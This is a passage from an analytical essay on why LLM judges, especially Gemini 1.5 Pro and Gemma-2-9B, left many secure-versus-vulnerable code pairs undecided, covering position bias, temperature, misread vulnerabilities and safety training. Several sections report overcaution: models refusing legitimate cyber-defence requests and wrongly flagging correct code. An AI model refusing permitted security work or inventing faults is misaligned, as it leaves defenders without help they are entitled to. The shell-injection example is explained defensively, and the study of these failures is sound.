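Order-swap ties, recorded when a judge changes its choice after the candidates swap places, can also be common. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) counted them in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, using four small downloadable models and a task from search-engine research. They gave each model a query and two passages that human assessors had graded differently, asked which passage was more relevant, and then asked again with the passages swapped. The models could not reply that the passages were equal.

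The two choices contradicted each other in roughly 30% to 45% of pairs, depending on the model and the dataset. (The lowest published rate is 23.8%, for Llama-3.2-3B, but this is probably a misprint for 29.8%, because that model's right, wrong and tied shares add up to 94%, while every other row adds up to 100%.) Even when one passage was among the best for the query and the other was irrelevant, the choices contradicted each other in nearly a third of cases.

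When a model chose the same passage both times, it was right in 85% to 93% of cases. That looks rather like Gemini 1.5 Pro's record on security, with many ties and few wrong winners. But the swapping procedure can produce this pattern from a mediocre judge. Suppose a judge picks the better passage 75% of the time, and its two attempts are independent. It will then be

- right both times in $0.75^2 \approx 56\%$ of pairs,
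- wrong both times in $0.25^2 \approx 6\%$,
- inconsistent in the remaining 38%.

The judge is right 75% of the time on any single attempt but 90% of the time on the pairs where it is consistent, because many of its errors become ties. Mistral-7B's actual results on one dataset were close to this: 56.5% right, 7.9% wrong and 35.6% tied.

Yu and colleagues interpret the ties as a failure to perceive the difference in quality, but their data suggest that many are more likely due to the order in which the passages were shown. In about 75% of the tied pairs, the model chose opposite passages in the two orders and gave each choice a probability above 95%. (This is the probability the model assigned to the word it output, not a confidence level it stated.) If the model had found the passages equal, we might expect probabilities closer to 50%.

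Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, separated the effect of position from the effects of wording and chance. They collected four votes at a time, using two wordings of the same prompt, each with the answers in both orders. The individual votes show whether wording or position produced a two–two split between answers A and B. If wording decides the votes, the judge picks A in both orders under one wording and B in both orders under the other. If position decides them, the judge picks whichever answer comes first all four times, so each answer gets two votes.

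Position explained nearly all of these splits for Qwen3.6-27B, a 2026 model from the Chinese company Alibaba. In 905 of 929 splits, the model had chosen the first answer all four times. These votes came from runs at temperature zero. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into the model's choice of words, and setting it to zero amounts to greedy decoding.

Lowering the temperature made Qwen more consistent from one call to the next, as one would expect, but it also made ties more common. The share of two–two splits rose from 19.1% at temperature one to 38.8% at temperature zero. Feng and colleagues divided the chance that two verdicts on the same pair disagree into parts with different causes:

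| Cause of disagreement (Qwen) | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness between identical calls | 35.4 points | 0.6 points |
| Order of the answers | 5.5 points | 17.8 points |
| Wording of the prompt | 1.1 points | 5.4 points |

At temperature one, randomness sometimes overrode the preference for the first position. Without that randomness, the preference decided more of the votes. The effect was much smaller for Google's Gemma 4 31B, where splits rose only from 6.9% to 7.8%, so it varies a great deal between models.

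How the researcher handles these splits can matter more than the change under study. When Feng and colleagues treated them as abstentions, they estimated that lowering the temperature reduced Qwen's accuracy by 1.9 percentage points. When they settled each split with a coin toss, which amounts to half credit, they estimated a gain of 8.0 points. Neither estimate is precise enough to rule out no change. The 9.8-point difference between them is more certain, and it comes entirely from the rule for ties.

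### Which format effects could have reached the 2024 result

The 2024 study did not use the procedures that produced most of these high tie rates. Its off-the-shelf judges gave no numerical scores, so equal scores could not produce ties. They also saw each pair in only one order, so ties could not come from verdicts that changed when the order was reversed. A judge that preferred the first position would have named a winner, sometimes the wrong one, which would have hidden ties rather than created them.

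The wording of the prompt could have affected the results. *The Coin Flip Judge?* reports that, in a test of two small OpenAI models, switching between two prompts with the same meaning changed the majority verdict in 25% of cases. That figure doesn't carry over to security, because the test used general questions and closely matched answers.

The 2024 prompt asked for feedback before the verdict, which could have brought coarse scoring into a direct comparison. A judge could take that request as an instruction to grade each program separately, and the natural grades for security are "secure" and "insecure". That two-value scale would be even coarser than GPT-5's, which had 20 values.

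Two observations make this plausible. In the later test of vulnerability labels described above, Gemma-2-9B gave both versions of a function the same label in about 87% of pairs. In the 2024 study, several judges tied more often on correctness, which also invites a yes-or-no answer, than on efficiency or human preference. Gemini 1.5 Flash, for example, left about 16% of correctness pairs undecided but almost none of the efficiency or preference pairs. This can only be part of the explanation, because other judges received the same prompt and never tied on security. Gemini 1.5 Pro also tied about nine times as often on security as on correctness.

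Greedy decoding, which the 2024 study used, could also have exaggerated the differences between judges. Feng and colleagues use a simple model of a choice between two verdicts. If $a$ measures how strongly the judge leans towards one of them, the probability of that verdict at temperature $T$ is

$$p(T) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a/T}}.$$

A judge that calls a tie 55% of the time at temperature 1 has $a \approx 0.2$. At temperature 0.2, it would call a tie about 73% of the time, and this rate would approach 100% as the temperature approaches zero. If the judge instead called a tie 45% of the time at temperature 1, the rate would fall toward zero as the temperature did.

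The formula is only a rough guide to what happened in 2024, because a real reply is a long series of word choices. But it means that Gemini 1.5 Pro may have favoured a tie only slightly on many of its 113 undecided pairs.

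## Could the judges have failed to understand the vulnerability?

Gemini 1.5 Pro probably failed to understand the vulnerability in at least two cases. Liu and colleagues printed two of its tied verdicts, and in both it missed the difference that made one program safer. Later, larger studies found that language models often make a similar mistake, giving a flawed function and its repaired version the same label. Misunderstanding is therefore a plausible cause of many of the 2024 ties, although some results suggest that the models had more information about the flaws than their verdicts reflected.

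### The published cases

One pair of programs looks up a running process by its ID number. Both versions use `ps`, a standard command that lists running processes. In outline, they differ like this:

```
# Version A
os.popen("ps -p " + pid)

# Version B
subprocess.run(["ps", "-p", pid])
```

In version A, `os.popen` passes the whole line to a shell, the program that interprets typed commands. Before running the line, the shell runs any command inside `$(...)` and inserts its output. If a visitor enters Liu and colleagues' example, `$(rm -rf *)`, as the process ID, the shell deletes the files in the current folder before `ps` starts. This is called command injection, and it is closely related to SQL injection.

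In version B, `subprocess.run` starts `ps` directly, without a shell. The visitor's text reaches `ps` as a single argument with no special meaning. The text isn't a valid process ID, so the lookup fails and no files are deleted.

Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that both versions were open to command injection, and called a tie. One possible source of the mistake is that `subprocess.run` does use a shell if the programmer sets `shell=True`, so a judge has to read how the program calls the function, not just its name. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the right version. All three developers chose the wrong one, so they saw a difference but got it backwards.

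In the second pair, one program used SHA-1 to compute a fingerprint and the other used SHA-256. SHA-1 is weaker because attackers can construct two different inputs with the same fingerprint. Gemini 1.5 Pro didn't mention this and instead discussed timing attacks, in which an attacker measures how long a program takes to compare a guess with a secret value. If the comparison stops at the first wrong character, a longer delay means more of the guess was right. Liu and colleagues accept that such an attack is possible in theory but consider it much less obvious and practical than the difference between SHA-1 and SHA-256.

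Gemini made a false statement about the first pair and left out the deciding fact about the second. SHA-1's weakness is very well known in computer security, so Gemini's training text almost certainly covered it. The second tie therefore looks more like a failure to use knowledge than a lack of it.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet made a mistake much like Gemini's first one. It wrote that both programs in a pair used the risky function `exec`, when only one did. If both had used it, a tie would have been a natural verdict, but Claude chose the wrong program as the winner.

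The same kind of misreading led one model to a tie and another to a wrong choice. In Liu and colleagues' correctness examples, Claude and DeepSeek V2.5 both made false claims about a program that builds palindromes, but both still named a winner. Misunderstanding a program is therefore not enough to produce a tie. The judge must also have some tendency to leave the question open, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's was much stronger than Claude's.

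Two cases are too few to represent Gemini's 113 undecided verdicts. If misunderstandings caused only half of them, two cases drawn at random would still both show a misunderstanding about a quarter of the time. Liu and colleagues also chose these two because they were interesting and easy to understand, not at random, and trimmed some of the code and replies for clarity.

### The developers as a comparison

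The developers, who had no safety training, also left most of the security pairs undecided. Liu and colleagues attribute this to a lack of specialist knowledge, although two-thirds of the developers had computer science degrees and 95% had more than two years' programming experience.

The developers' results show that a judge can produce many ties by not seeing the flaw, but they don't show that Gemini's ties arose in the same way. Developers who saw no difference could call a tie because their instructions let them mark a pair as equally secure. The prompt told the models to name a winner, so Gemini had to go against its instructions to call a tie.

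The os.popen case also shows how poorly the two kinds of judge can match on an individual pair, since Gemini tied while the developers were unanimous, though wrong. The published results don't show how often Gemini and the developers tied on the same pairs. A large overlap would suggest that both had trouble with the same flaws.

### Gemma after further training

The best evidence that Gemma-2-9B could recognise the flaws is its performance after Liu and colleagues fine-tuned it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. Before fine-tuning, it picked the secure program in 11 of 207 pairs and left the rest undecided. Afterwards, the two main versions picked the secure program in 191 pairs (92.3%) and 200 pairs (96.6%), and left none undecided.

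The training examples came from two sources, both of which involved Llama 3 70B, a larger model made by Meta. For the first, Llama 3 70B turned programmers' real code changes into 20,641 pairs of "before" and "after" versions. For the second, a smaller Llama model wrote programs and Llama 3 70B criticised and improved them, which gave 41,595 pairs. In every pair, the later version counted as the better one.

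Liu and colleagues trained two kinds of judge on these pairs. One outputs only the letter A or B, and the other writes feedback in ordinary language before its verdict, as the original Gemma did. The table gives the percentage of security pairs that each fine-tuned version of Gemma-2-9B got right.

| Training examples | Letter only | Written feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Code changes | 82.1 | 95.1 |
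| Criticised programs | 86.5 | 97.6 |
| Both, in one training run | 87.9 | 97.6 |
| Both, by averaging two trained models | 92.3 | 96.6 |

The letter-only judges could not call a tie, so their lack of undecided verdicts means little. The other judges could have written that neither program was better but never did, and they scored higher than the letter-only judges in every row. Being unable to call a tie therefore doesn't explain the high scores.

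One possible reading of this improvement is that Gemma-2-9B could already tell the programs apart, and the training only taught it to pick one. None of the training pairs was a tie, because Llama 3 70B had filtered out the cases it judged to show no clear improvement. The results on other criteria fit this reading. Gemma's correctness score rose only from 52.4% to about 57%, and its efficiency score by less than four points, so the training did not make it a much better judge of code in general.

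Or the training may have taught Gemma which code is secure. Llama 3 70B had itself picked the secure program in 198 of the 207 test pairs, and its instructions for criticising programs listed security among the weaknesses to look for. Llama 3 8B provides some support for this reading. Before training, it almost never called a tie, but it chose the vulnerable program 19 times. After the same training, the version that writes feedback chose it only three times, so the training must have done more than stop the model from calling ties.

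Memorised answers are unlikely to be the cause. Liu and colleagues compared the text of the training and test programs and found that at most 1.7% of the better test programs closely matched a better program in the training data.

Both readings could be true at once, and the published scores can't distinguish between them. Doing so would require knowing which program the original Gemma would have picked if ties weren't allowed, and Liu and colleagues don't report that.

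### How the question affects the answer

A judge's security score also depends on the wording of the question. When Liu and colleagues left the criterion blank, the two judges' scores fell by 13.2% and 19.5% relative to their original levels. A general criterion lowered one judge's score by only 2.9 percentage points and left the other's unchanged.

A missing criterion can't explain the 2024 ties, though. The judges in this experiment were fine-tuned, letter-only Mistral models, which cannot tie, and Gemini and Gemma had received the full security criterion.

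Damie and colleagues found a much smaller effect of wording in *TOSSS*, their forced-choice benchmark. A prompt that asked for the more secure version raised the average score by only 2.1 percentage points in C and C++ and 2.9 points in Java, compared with a prompt that didn't mention security. It even lowered the C and C++ score of Codestral 2508, a Mistral model specialised for code, from 68.0% to 60.8%. Liu and colleagues' judges may have been more sensitive to wording because every training example had included a criterion, which made a blank one unfamiliar.

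### Choosing the safer version and labelling each version

*TOSSS* did not let models abstain or call a tie. Their scores ranged from 0.48 to 0.89 across both prompts and both groups of languages, while guessing would score 0.5. The difference between vulnerable and repaired code can be small. In one example, the vulnerable function copies a network address without first checking that there is one to copy, so an attacker could crash the program. The repaired version adds that check.

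When the prompt asked for the more secure version, Claude Opus 4.6 chose correctly in 88.4% of the C and C++ pairs and GPT-5.4 in 86.8%. Llama 3 70B scored 72.1%, compared with 96.6% on the 2024 pairs.

Models do much worse when they have to label each version separately. The best-known test of this kind is PrimeVul, a 2024 benchmark that pairs each vulnerable function with its repaired version. A model gets a pair right only if it labels the original vulnerable and the repair not vulnerable. GPT-4, prompted to reason step by step, got 12.9% of the pairs right.

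Newer models have not improved much on that figure. In September 2026, *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* reported results from 7% to 18% for seven models on 200 of the PrimeVul pairs, with Claude Opus 4.8 at 9% and GPT-5.2 at 8%. It also gave results for 68 models and model set-ups on a larger set of 1,000 pairs of C and C++ functions. For six of these, the table shows the percentage of pairs in which the model labelled each version vulnerable. A few pairs had no usable label.

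| Model | Flawed version only (correct) | Both | Neither | Repaired version only | Correct when the labels differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 25.4 | 53.0 | 17.9 | 3.7 | 87 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.7 | 44.3 | 23.7 | 11.2 | 65 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17.7 | 53.3 | 27.1 | 1.9 | 90 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17.3 | 67.0 | 10.0 | 4.7 | 79 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.1 | 81.9 | 5.1 | 1.9 | 85 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 5.9 | 62.1 | 24.6 | 6.5 | 48 |

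Claude Opus 4.8 gave both versions the same label in about 80% of pairs. When its labels differed, they were right nine times out of ten. Gemini 1.5 Pro had a similar record in 2024, when it tied on most pairs but was nearly always right when it named a winner. Gemma-2-9B also gave most pairs matching labels, but was no better than chance on the rest. A model can therefore give matching labels frequently whether it recognises some of the flaws or almost none.

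A simple calculation shows how low these scores are. Suppose that a model ignores the difference between the versions and labels each function vulnerable with probability $p$. It will then get

$$p(1-p)$$

of the pairs right. This is 25% if $p$ is one half, so tossing a coin for each function would have beaten 65 of the 68. Such a model would label both versions vulnerable with probability $p^2$. Claude Opus 4.8 labelled 63% of all functions vulnerable, so $p^2$ is about 40%, but it labelled both versions vulnerable in 53% of pairs. Nearly all the models gave matching labels more often than independent labelling would. Their labels evidently depended more on the code that the two versions had in common than on the repair.

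Training on pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions doesn't eliminate ties. *PatchCon* (2026) describes a small classifier trained this way. It swapped the two labels in 12% of pairs, more often than any model it was compared with, but most of its failures were still pairs in which both functions got the same label. The classifier isn't used for conversation and receives no requests it could refuse, so caution from safety training is an unlikely cause.

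The labelling tests are harder than the 2024 comparisons in two respects. In most of them, the model sees one version at a time, so it can't see what the repair changed. The model can also label both versions vulnerable. *TREAT* (2025) comes closer to the 2024 task by showing both versions together, but it still collects a separate label for each.

The flaws are also harder to find. The 2024 pairs contain only flaws that a static analyzer had detected by matching patterns. *Calibration Without Comprehension* (2026) reports that Semgrep, a widely used static analyzer, found 0.3% of the flaws in one of the paper's two test sets and none in the other. A model that fails on flaws like these could still recognise a call to `exec`. Some of the functions may also be vulnerable only because of how other code uses them. But many pairs must be solvable, because a system of cooperating agents that first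 worked out what the code was supposed to do got 64% of the PrimeVul pairs right.

Even with half credit for matching labels, Claude Opus 4.8 would score about 58% when labelling the 1,000 pairs. The older Opus 4.6 scored 88% on the C and C++ pairs in *TOSSS*, where it had to choose the safer function. The comparison is rough because the functions differ, but it suggests that a model may call both programs vulnerable and still pick the safer one when it has to choose.

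However, a model can pick the safer function without understanding the flaw. In the 1,000 pairs, the repaired version is longer 87.5% of the time, because a repair usually adds something, such as a check. Always choosing the longer function would therefore score 87.5%, about as much as the best models scored in *TOSSS*. The repairs in *TOSSS* come from the same kind of source, and Damie and colleagues compare the models' scores only with random guessing. Some of the models' success may come from a general preference for code with more checks.

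Correct labels also don't prove that a model understood the flaw. In *Beyond True or False*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared the explanations of ten models, from GPT-3.5 to Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4, with the known causes of 114 flaws. In 30.3% of the correct verdicts, the model gave the wrong cause. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly called a function vulnerable but blamed a harmless line and praised the flawed line as good practice. Even Grok-4 and DeepSeek-R1 reasoned correctly about both versions of the code in fewer than 30% of pairs. So Gemini 1.5 Pro may have made some of its 91 correct choices in 2024 without understanding the flaw.

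In the same work, the models often did better when the prompt named the type of flaw to look for. Lu and colleagues tested this on 100 simple programs from a collection built for testing code-analysis tools, using a score that falls when a model misses flaws or reports false ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 69 with a general prompt and 96 with one that named the flaw type. Those scores fell to 23 and 80 after Lu and colleagues renamed variables and added code that does nothing.

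The model clearly had relevant knowledge that it didn't show when given the general prompt, though naming the type of vulnerability also gives away part of the answer. Like the general prompt, the 2024 prompt mentioned security but no particular flaw. Gemini 1.5 Pro might not have brought up timing attacks if the prompt had mentioned outdated fingerprint methods.

### Finding fault with correct code

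In both published ties, Gemini 1.5 Pro found fault with both programs, including the safer one. Models that review code often do this. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues, 2026) tested six leading models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each wrongly reported a vulnerability in 10% to 50% of the cases where there was none.

Models can also find fault with both programs when the question isn't about security. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, asked five models whether programs did what their descriptions required. Each task came with a correct program and a faulty one, and the model saw one program at a time. On a set of 164 tasks, GPT-4o rejected 43 of the correct programs when it only had to answer yes or no. When it also had to explain its objections and repair the code, it rejected 120 of the correct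 programs and all 164 faulty ones, so it found fault with both programs in 73% of the pairs. That is a larger share than the share of security pairs that Gemini 1.5 Pro left undecided.

When the models rejected correct programs, their reasons were mostly false claims about what the code does. In 48% of 4,190 explanations, they alleged an error in the program's logic, often without an example that anyone could check. In another 14%, they cited a requirement that the task didn't contain. They rarely complained about style or speed.

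This suggests another way the 2024 prompt's request for feedback could have encouraged ties, since a judge that looks for faults in each program will often find some in both. But the effect varies between models. On the 164 tasks, asking for an explanation raised GPT-4o's rejections of correct programs from 26% to 59%, while those of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash went from 26% to 23%. Gemini's rejections increased, to 34%, only when it also had to repair the code. This is indirect evidence about the security ties, because neither model is the Gemini model from the 2024 study and the tasks tested judgments of correctness rather than security.

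### Looking for knowledge inside the model

A model's written verdict is one sign of what it can recognise. Researchers with access to its inner workings can also look at the probabilities it assigns to words, or at its activations, which are the numbers it computes internally while it reads a text.

In *Do Language Models Prefer Vulnerable Code?*, Melo, Reis and colleagues measured the probability that six small code models assigned to the code before and after repair for 2,422 vulnerabilities. The models gave the vulnerable version a higher probability in about 92% of cases. These were base models, not yet trained to follow instructions or avoid harm. Taken at face value, the result suggests that they had learned to prefer insecure code.

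However, the measure depends heavily on length. To get the probability of a whole text, one adds up the logarithms of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$\log P(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log P(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1}).$$

Each logarithm is zero or negative, so every additional token tends to lower the total. In one of Melo and colleagues' examples, the average token lowered it by about 1.6. At that rate, 75 extra tokens would lower it by about 120, and the repaired versions were on average between 71 and 136 tokens longer, depending on the model. In that example, the repair only reordered two steps, and the totals differed by just 5. Much of the 92% may therefore be due to the length of the repairs, and the figure is weak evidence of whether the models could recognise a flaw.

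Gemma-2-9B's answer probabilities provide a more direct test. If the model had recognised the flaws but worded its verdicts cautiously, it should have given a higher probability to "yes, this code is vulnerable" for the flawed version than for the repaired one. *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* reports that it did so in only 51.4% of the 1,000 pairs, close to chance, so on these functions, at least, cautious wording was not hiding a clear preference.

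The model's activations did contain information about the repair. The same work used a probe, a simple classifier trained to detect a property from a model's activations. The probe rated the flawed version as more vulnerable in 80.8% of pairs. A comparable classifier that used only counts of words and symbols in the code did so in 72.8%, so part of the probe's result comes from features visible in the text.

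Differences in length affect this test too, this time in the probes' favor. On 564 pairs in which the two versions were almost equally long, probes on 67 models still had a median score of 78%, against 64% for the word-counting classifier. But on the 125 pairs where the repair removed code, the median was 55%, barely above chance. The probes seem to have detected the kind of code that repairs add rather than the flaw itself. Nobody has tested whether the models use this information when they give a verdict.

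## Could safety training have caused the ties?

Safety training could have caused some of the 2024 ties, but the evidence is indirect and much of it counts against this explanation. Most of the ties came from one company's models, and three of those models gave far more ties on security than on anything else, which supports the explanation. However, a model that often refused to help security defenders gave no ties on security in the 2024 study, and Google's own tests show that Gemini 1.5 Pro readily attempted hacking exercises.

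### What Liu and colleagues suggested

Liu and colleagues made two remarks about safety. One is in the appendix, after the two pairs that Gemini 1.5 Pro misjudged. They wrote that its ties "could also possibly come from a design intended to enhance model safety". The word "also" suggests they meant this in addition to the mistakes they had just described.

"Design" is broader than "training" and could include hidden instructions that a company adds to each conversation, or a filter on what the model writes. But the team ran Gemma on their own machines, so for Gemma the design would have to be in the model itself.

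The other remark is in the main text and covers both Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemma 2. Liu and colleagues wrote that such ties can be "benign for mitigating potential security risks from deceptive prompts". They had in mind a person who claims to want a code review but really wants help with an attack. A tie gives that person less help because it doesn't identify the weaker program.

This defence works only if the tie withholds something useful, and the two published ties withheld little. In the process-lookup pair, Gemini named command injection, the attack that works on the vulnerable version. Anyone with both programs can also compare them line by line and see what the repair changed. A vaguer tie might protect more, but it would be just as unhelpful to an honest developer.

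Liu and colleagues tested neither remark. They could not have compared Gemini 1.5 Pro with a version that lacked safety training, because Google offered the model only as a finished service.

### Three ways it could happen

Liu and colleagues don't explain how safety training would lead to a tie. At least three explanations are possible. These come from reasoning rather than findings, but they predict different results.

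The model may be reluctant to say which code can be attacked. Safety training teaches it not to help attackers, and pointing out a weakness may resemble such help. If this reluctance causes the ties, the model's replies should be vague about the flaw. Ties should also become more common as the request sounds more like an attack, and models that often refuse security requests should tie often.

Alternatively, if its training rewarded warnings, the model may find some danger in almost any program and declare a tie because both programs look dangerous. If so, its replies should list flaws in both, including some that don't exist, and it should also raise false alarms about safe code that it sees alone.

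Or the model may have learned to prefer balance. Chatbots often decline to take sides on contested questions such as politics, and they could do the same when comparing programs. If so, the replies should describe the merits of each program, and ties should be common on any subject where reasonable people disagree.

Gemini's two published replies look most like a habit of warning, since Gemini found fault with the safer program in both. But a model can find fault with everything for reasons unrelated to safety training, as GPT-4o did when it reviewed programs for correctness.

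### What Google has written about its training

Google's four models produced more than four-fifths of the undecided security verdicts in the 2024 study. Google's safety training could explain this if it made the models wary of security questions, but so could the many other things that models from one company have in common.

*Gemma 2* (Gemma Team, 2024), Google's technical report on those models, describes some of the overlap. Gemma 2 splits text into tokens the same way Gemini does. A larger "teacher" model wrote most of the example answers that Google used for fine-tuning. The 9B model also learned to match a larger model's word probabilities in its main training phase, a method called distillation. If the teacher tended to hedge about code for any reason, Gemma could have learned to do the same.

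The report also sets out what the safety training was for. Google wanted the models to avoid six kinds of content:

- sexual abuse and exploitation of children,
- personal information that could lead to harm,
- hate speech and harassment,
- dangerous or malicious content, including instructions for harmful activities,
- sexually explicit content,
- medical advice that contradicts the scientific consensus.

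Help with a cyberattack would presumably count as dangerous or malicious content, but telling a developer which of two programs is safer would not obviously fall under any of the six categories.

Google did train Gemma 2 to hedge, but the aim was to reduce hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. The team included examples that encouraged "hedging, and refusals to minimize hallucinations", and found that they made the models more accurate on factual questions. It did this "following Gemini", which implies that Google had used similar examples for its Gemini models.

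A serious rival explanation is that a model that has learned to hedge when it is uncertain about a fact may also call a tie when it can't tell two programs apart. In that case, training for accuracy rather than safety would have caused the tie. This explanation works only if Gemini 1.5 Pro did not detect its many errors when judging correctness, where it rarely hedged.

The results for the two Gemma models in the 2024 study are also hard to explain by safety training alone. Google applied the same safety policies to both models. When human raters compared their answers to safety-related prompts with GPT-4o's, the 9B model scored 57.8% and the 27B model 55%, with ties counted as half a win. By that measure, the two were about equally safe, but the 9B model left about 95% of the security pairs undecided and the 27B model about 30%.

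A similar comparison is possible for Gemini. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's report on a later generation, includes results for slightly newer versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro and 1.5 Flash than Liu and colleagues used. Google had other Gemini models write prompts designed to provoke bad answers, and a set of judges scored the replies.

| Model | Broke the policy on dangerous content | Was unhelpful |
|---|---|---|
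| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 43.5% | 8.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 38.3% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.3% | 6.1% |

Gemini 1.5 Pro was, if anything, slightly less cautious than 1.5 Flash, yet it tied more than three times as often on security questions. If stronger safety training produced more ties, we would expect Flash to tie more often. But the test covered dangerous content in general, and a model could be lax about most of it and still be strict about code.

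Google trained its newer models to refuse fewer harmless requests, and the same report describes them as "more willing to engage with prompts where previous models may have over-refused". Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 14.8% better than 1.5 Pro on Google's measure of helpfulness and instruction-following. These remarks are about refusals, and a tie is not a refusal, but they make it more plausible that some of the 1.5 models' caution was misplaced.

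*Gemini* (2023), Google's report on the first models of that name, describes safety training on about 20 types of harm and notes that a reply such as "I cannot help with that" is harmless but of no use to the person asking. A tie on a secure–vulnerable pair is also harmless and equally unhelpful.

Google's published aims also don't treat withholding judgment as wrong in itself. In tests with photographs of people, *Gemini 2.5* counts inferences that the picture and prompt don't support as faults, and treats declining to answer as the ideal response. A tie would be consistent with these aims, and with OpenAI's rules on expressing uncertainty, if the code did not settle the question, but the code in the 2024 pairs usually did.

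### Reluctance to discuss attacks

The clearest evidence that models refuse legitimate security work comes from a study that Campbell and colleagues published in March 2026. In it, three models refused 12.2% of requests from students at the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition. The team identified refusals with a program that searched the replies for phrases typical of refusals.

The refusal rate depended heavily on the task. It was highest for system hardening, which means closing weak points before anybody attacks them:

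| Task | Refused |
|---|---|
| System hardening | 43.8% |
| Analysis of malicious software | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Response to an incident | 18.9% |
| Reading system logs | 0% |

Vulnerability assessment is the closest of these tasks to comparing two programs for security. If the 2024 judges had declined at the rate found for that task, each would have left about 47 of the 207 pairs undecided. Most left fewer than 40, and three left none.

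The models also refused more often when a request contained words such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell" (30.5%, against 11.2% for other requests). Campbell and colleagues describe the two groups of requests as equivalent in meaning, but this is doubtful. The published rates imply that only about 120 of the 2,390 requests contained such words, and those requests may have involved different tasks. A student analysing malicious software, for example, is more likely to mention a payload than one reading logs.

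The models seem to have reacted to a request's general resemblance to harmful requests, not only to single words. Campbell and colleagues trained classifiers to predict which requests the models would refuse. A classifier that used attack vocabulary and claims of authorisation scored 0.572, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. One that used a numerical summary of the whole request's meaning scored 0.827.

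The 2024 prompt had little of that resemblance, since it asked for feedback and a verdict much as a teacher might. Some of the programs contained risky function calls, so the code itself may have looked suspicious, but somebody else had written it and the judge only had to evaluate it.

The results for individual models fit the reluctance theory poorly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused most often in the competition study, at 19.5%, compared with 10.2% for GPT-4o and 6.6% for Llama 3.3 70B. At that rate, it would have left about 40 of the 207 security pairs in the 2024 study undecided, but it decided all of them. A refusal would also have counted as undecided, so Claude evidently didn't refuse any comparisons.

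So a model can be very cautious with people who defend computers and still give a definite verdict on every pair of programs. This doesn't rule out safety training as the cause of ties in Google's models, because Campbell and colleagues tested none of them, and safety training may make some companies' models refuse and others' hedge. The study also measured only refusals, so it can't show how often a cautious model would call a tie.

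Google's own hacking tests are harder to reconcile with reluctance. The *Gemma 2* report gives results for capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into a simulated server and retrieve a secret. On a public set of 76 challenges, Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 62 and Gemma 2 27B solved 34. A model that breaks into servers in an exercise is not generally unwilling to work out what can be attacked. (The models may have behaved differently because the tasks were plainly exercises.)

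Google regards the ability to find vulnerabilities as sensitive, and tests for it alongside hacking and knowledge of dangerous weapons as one of several abilities relevant to extreme risks. In a multiple-choice test on the paired functions from PrimeVul, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 51% and Gemma 2 27B scored 50%. The Gemma Team calls results like these close to chance.

Those scores suggest poor ability more than reluctance. A model that avoided the subject would presumably have left questions unanswered and scored below 50%. But models from other companies also do badly on PrimeVul, so poor ability doesn't explain why Google's models tied more than the rest.

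### Warning about every risk

A habit of warning fits the published replies better than reluctance does. It also fits the later test, in which Gemma-2-9B usually labelled both the flawed and the repaired version of a function vulnerable. But it is hard to link this habit to safety training in Google's models, because some models from other companies labelled both versions vulnerable even more often.

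Some evidence suggests that Google's newer models are unusually wary as judges. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) tested six judges on 300 requests for automated decisions or for advice in regulated fields such as finance. Fifty came from an existing benchmark, and the rest were variations with different names, places and currencies. Each judge had to label each request safe, unsafe or dual-use, meaning that it could serve either a harmless or a harmful purpose.

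| Judge | Safe | Dual-use | Remainder (unsafe) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 12.7% | 58.8% | 28.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.5% | 25.1% | 29.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 67.9% | 29.4% | 2.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73.2% | 13.8% | 13.0% |
| Command A | 75.3% | 23.7% | 1.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% | 16.2% | 2.9% |

The two Google models were by far the least likely to call a request safe. This is the best sign outside the 2024 study that Google's model families tend to be cautious judges. The middle label is a little like a tie because it avoids a firm answer.

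But Gemma 3 didn't avoid firm answers in general. When the same judges labelled 56 requests about violence, crime and similar subjects, Gemma 3 called only 5.6% of them dual-use, the lowest share of the six judges, and none of them safe. This pattern fits a judge with a low threshold for labelling requests dangerous. Vishnubhotla and colleagues consider its dual-use label reasonable for the advice requests.

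The ranking also changed with the question. When the judges rated replies to the advice requests instead of the requests themselves, Claude Haiku 4.5 was the outlier. It rated most replies unsafe, with the explanation that a language model should not give such advice in regulated fields. A company's judges can therefore look unusually cautious on one question but not on another. Vishnubhotla and colleagues showed the judges one item at a time and did not ask about code, so their results apply to the 2024 ties only by analogy.

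### A preference for balance

A general preference for balance is the least likely of the three explanations, because Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemma-2-9B almost always picked a winner on human preference, where ties would have been most natural.

Models that sound balanced in conversation also tend to be more decisive when they act as judges. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel and colleagues, 2025) collected about 900 questions on which people disagree, covering moral dilemmas, politics, social customs, matters of taste and unsolved scientific problems, such as whether there are parallel universes. It tested five models in several roles, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral 7B.

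In one role, the model answered the question and could call it debatable. In another, it was a pairwise judge that read two short answers, one for each side, and could pick a winner or call a tie. Another copy of the same model had written both answers, and the team varied their order.

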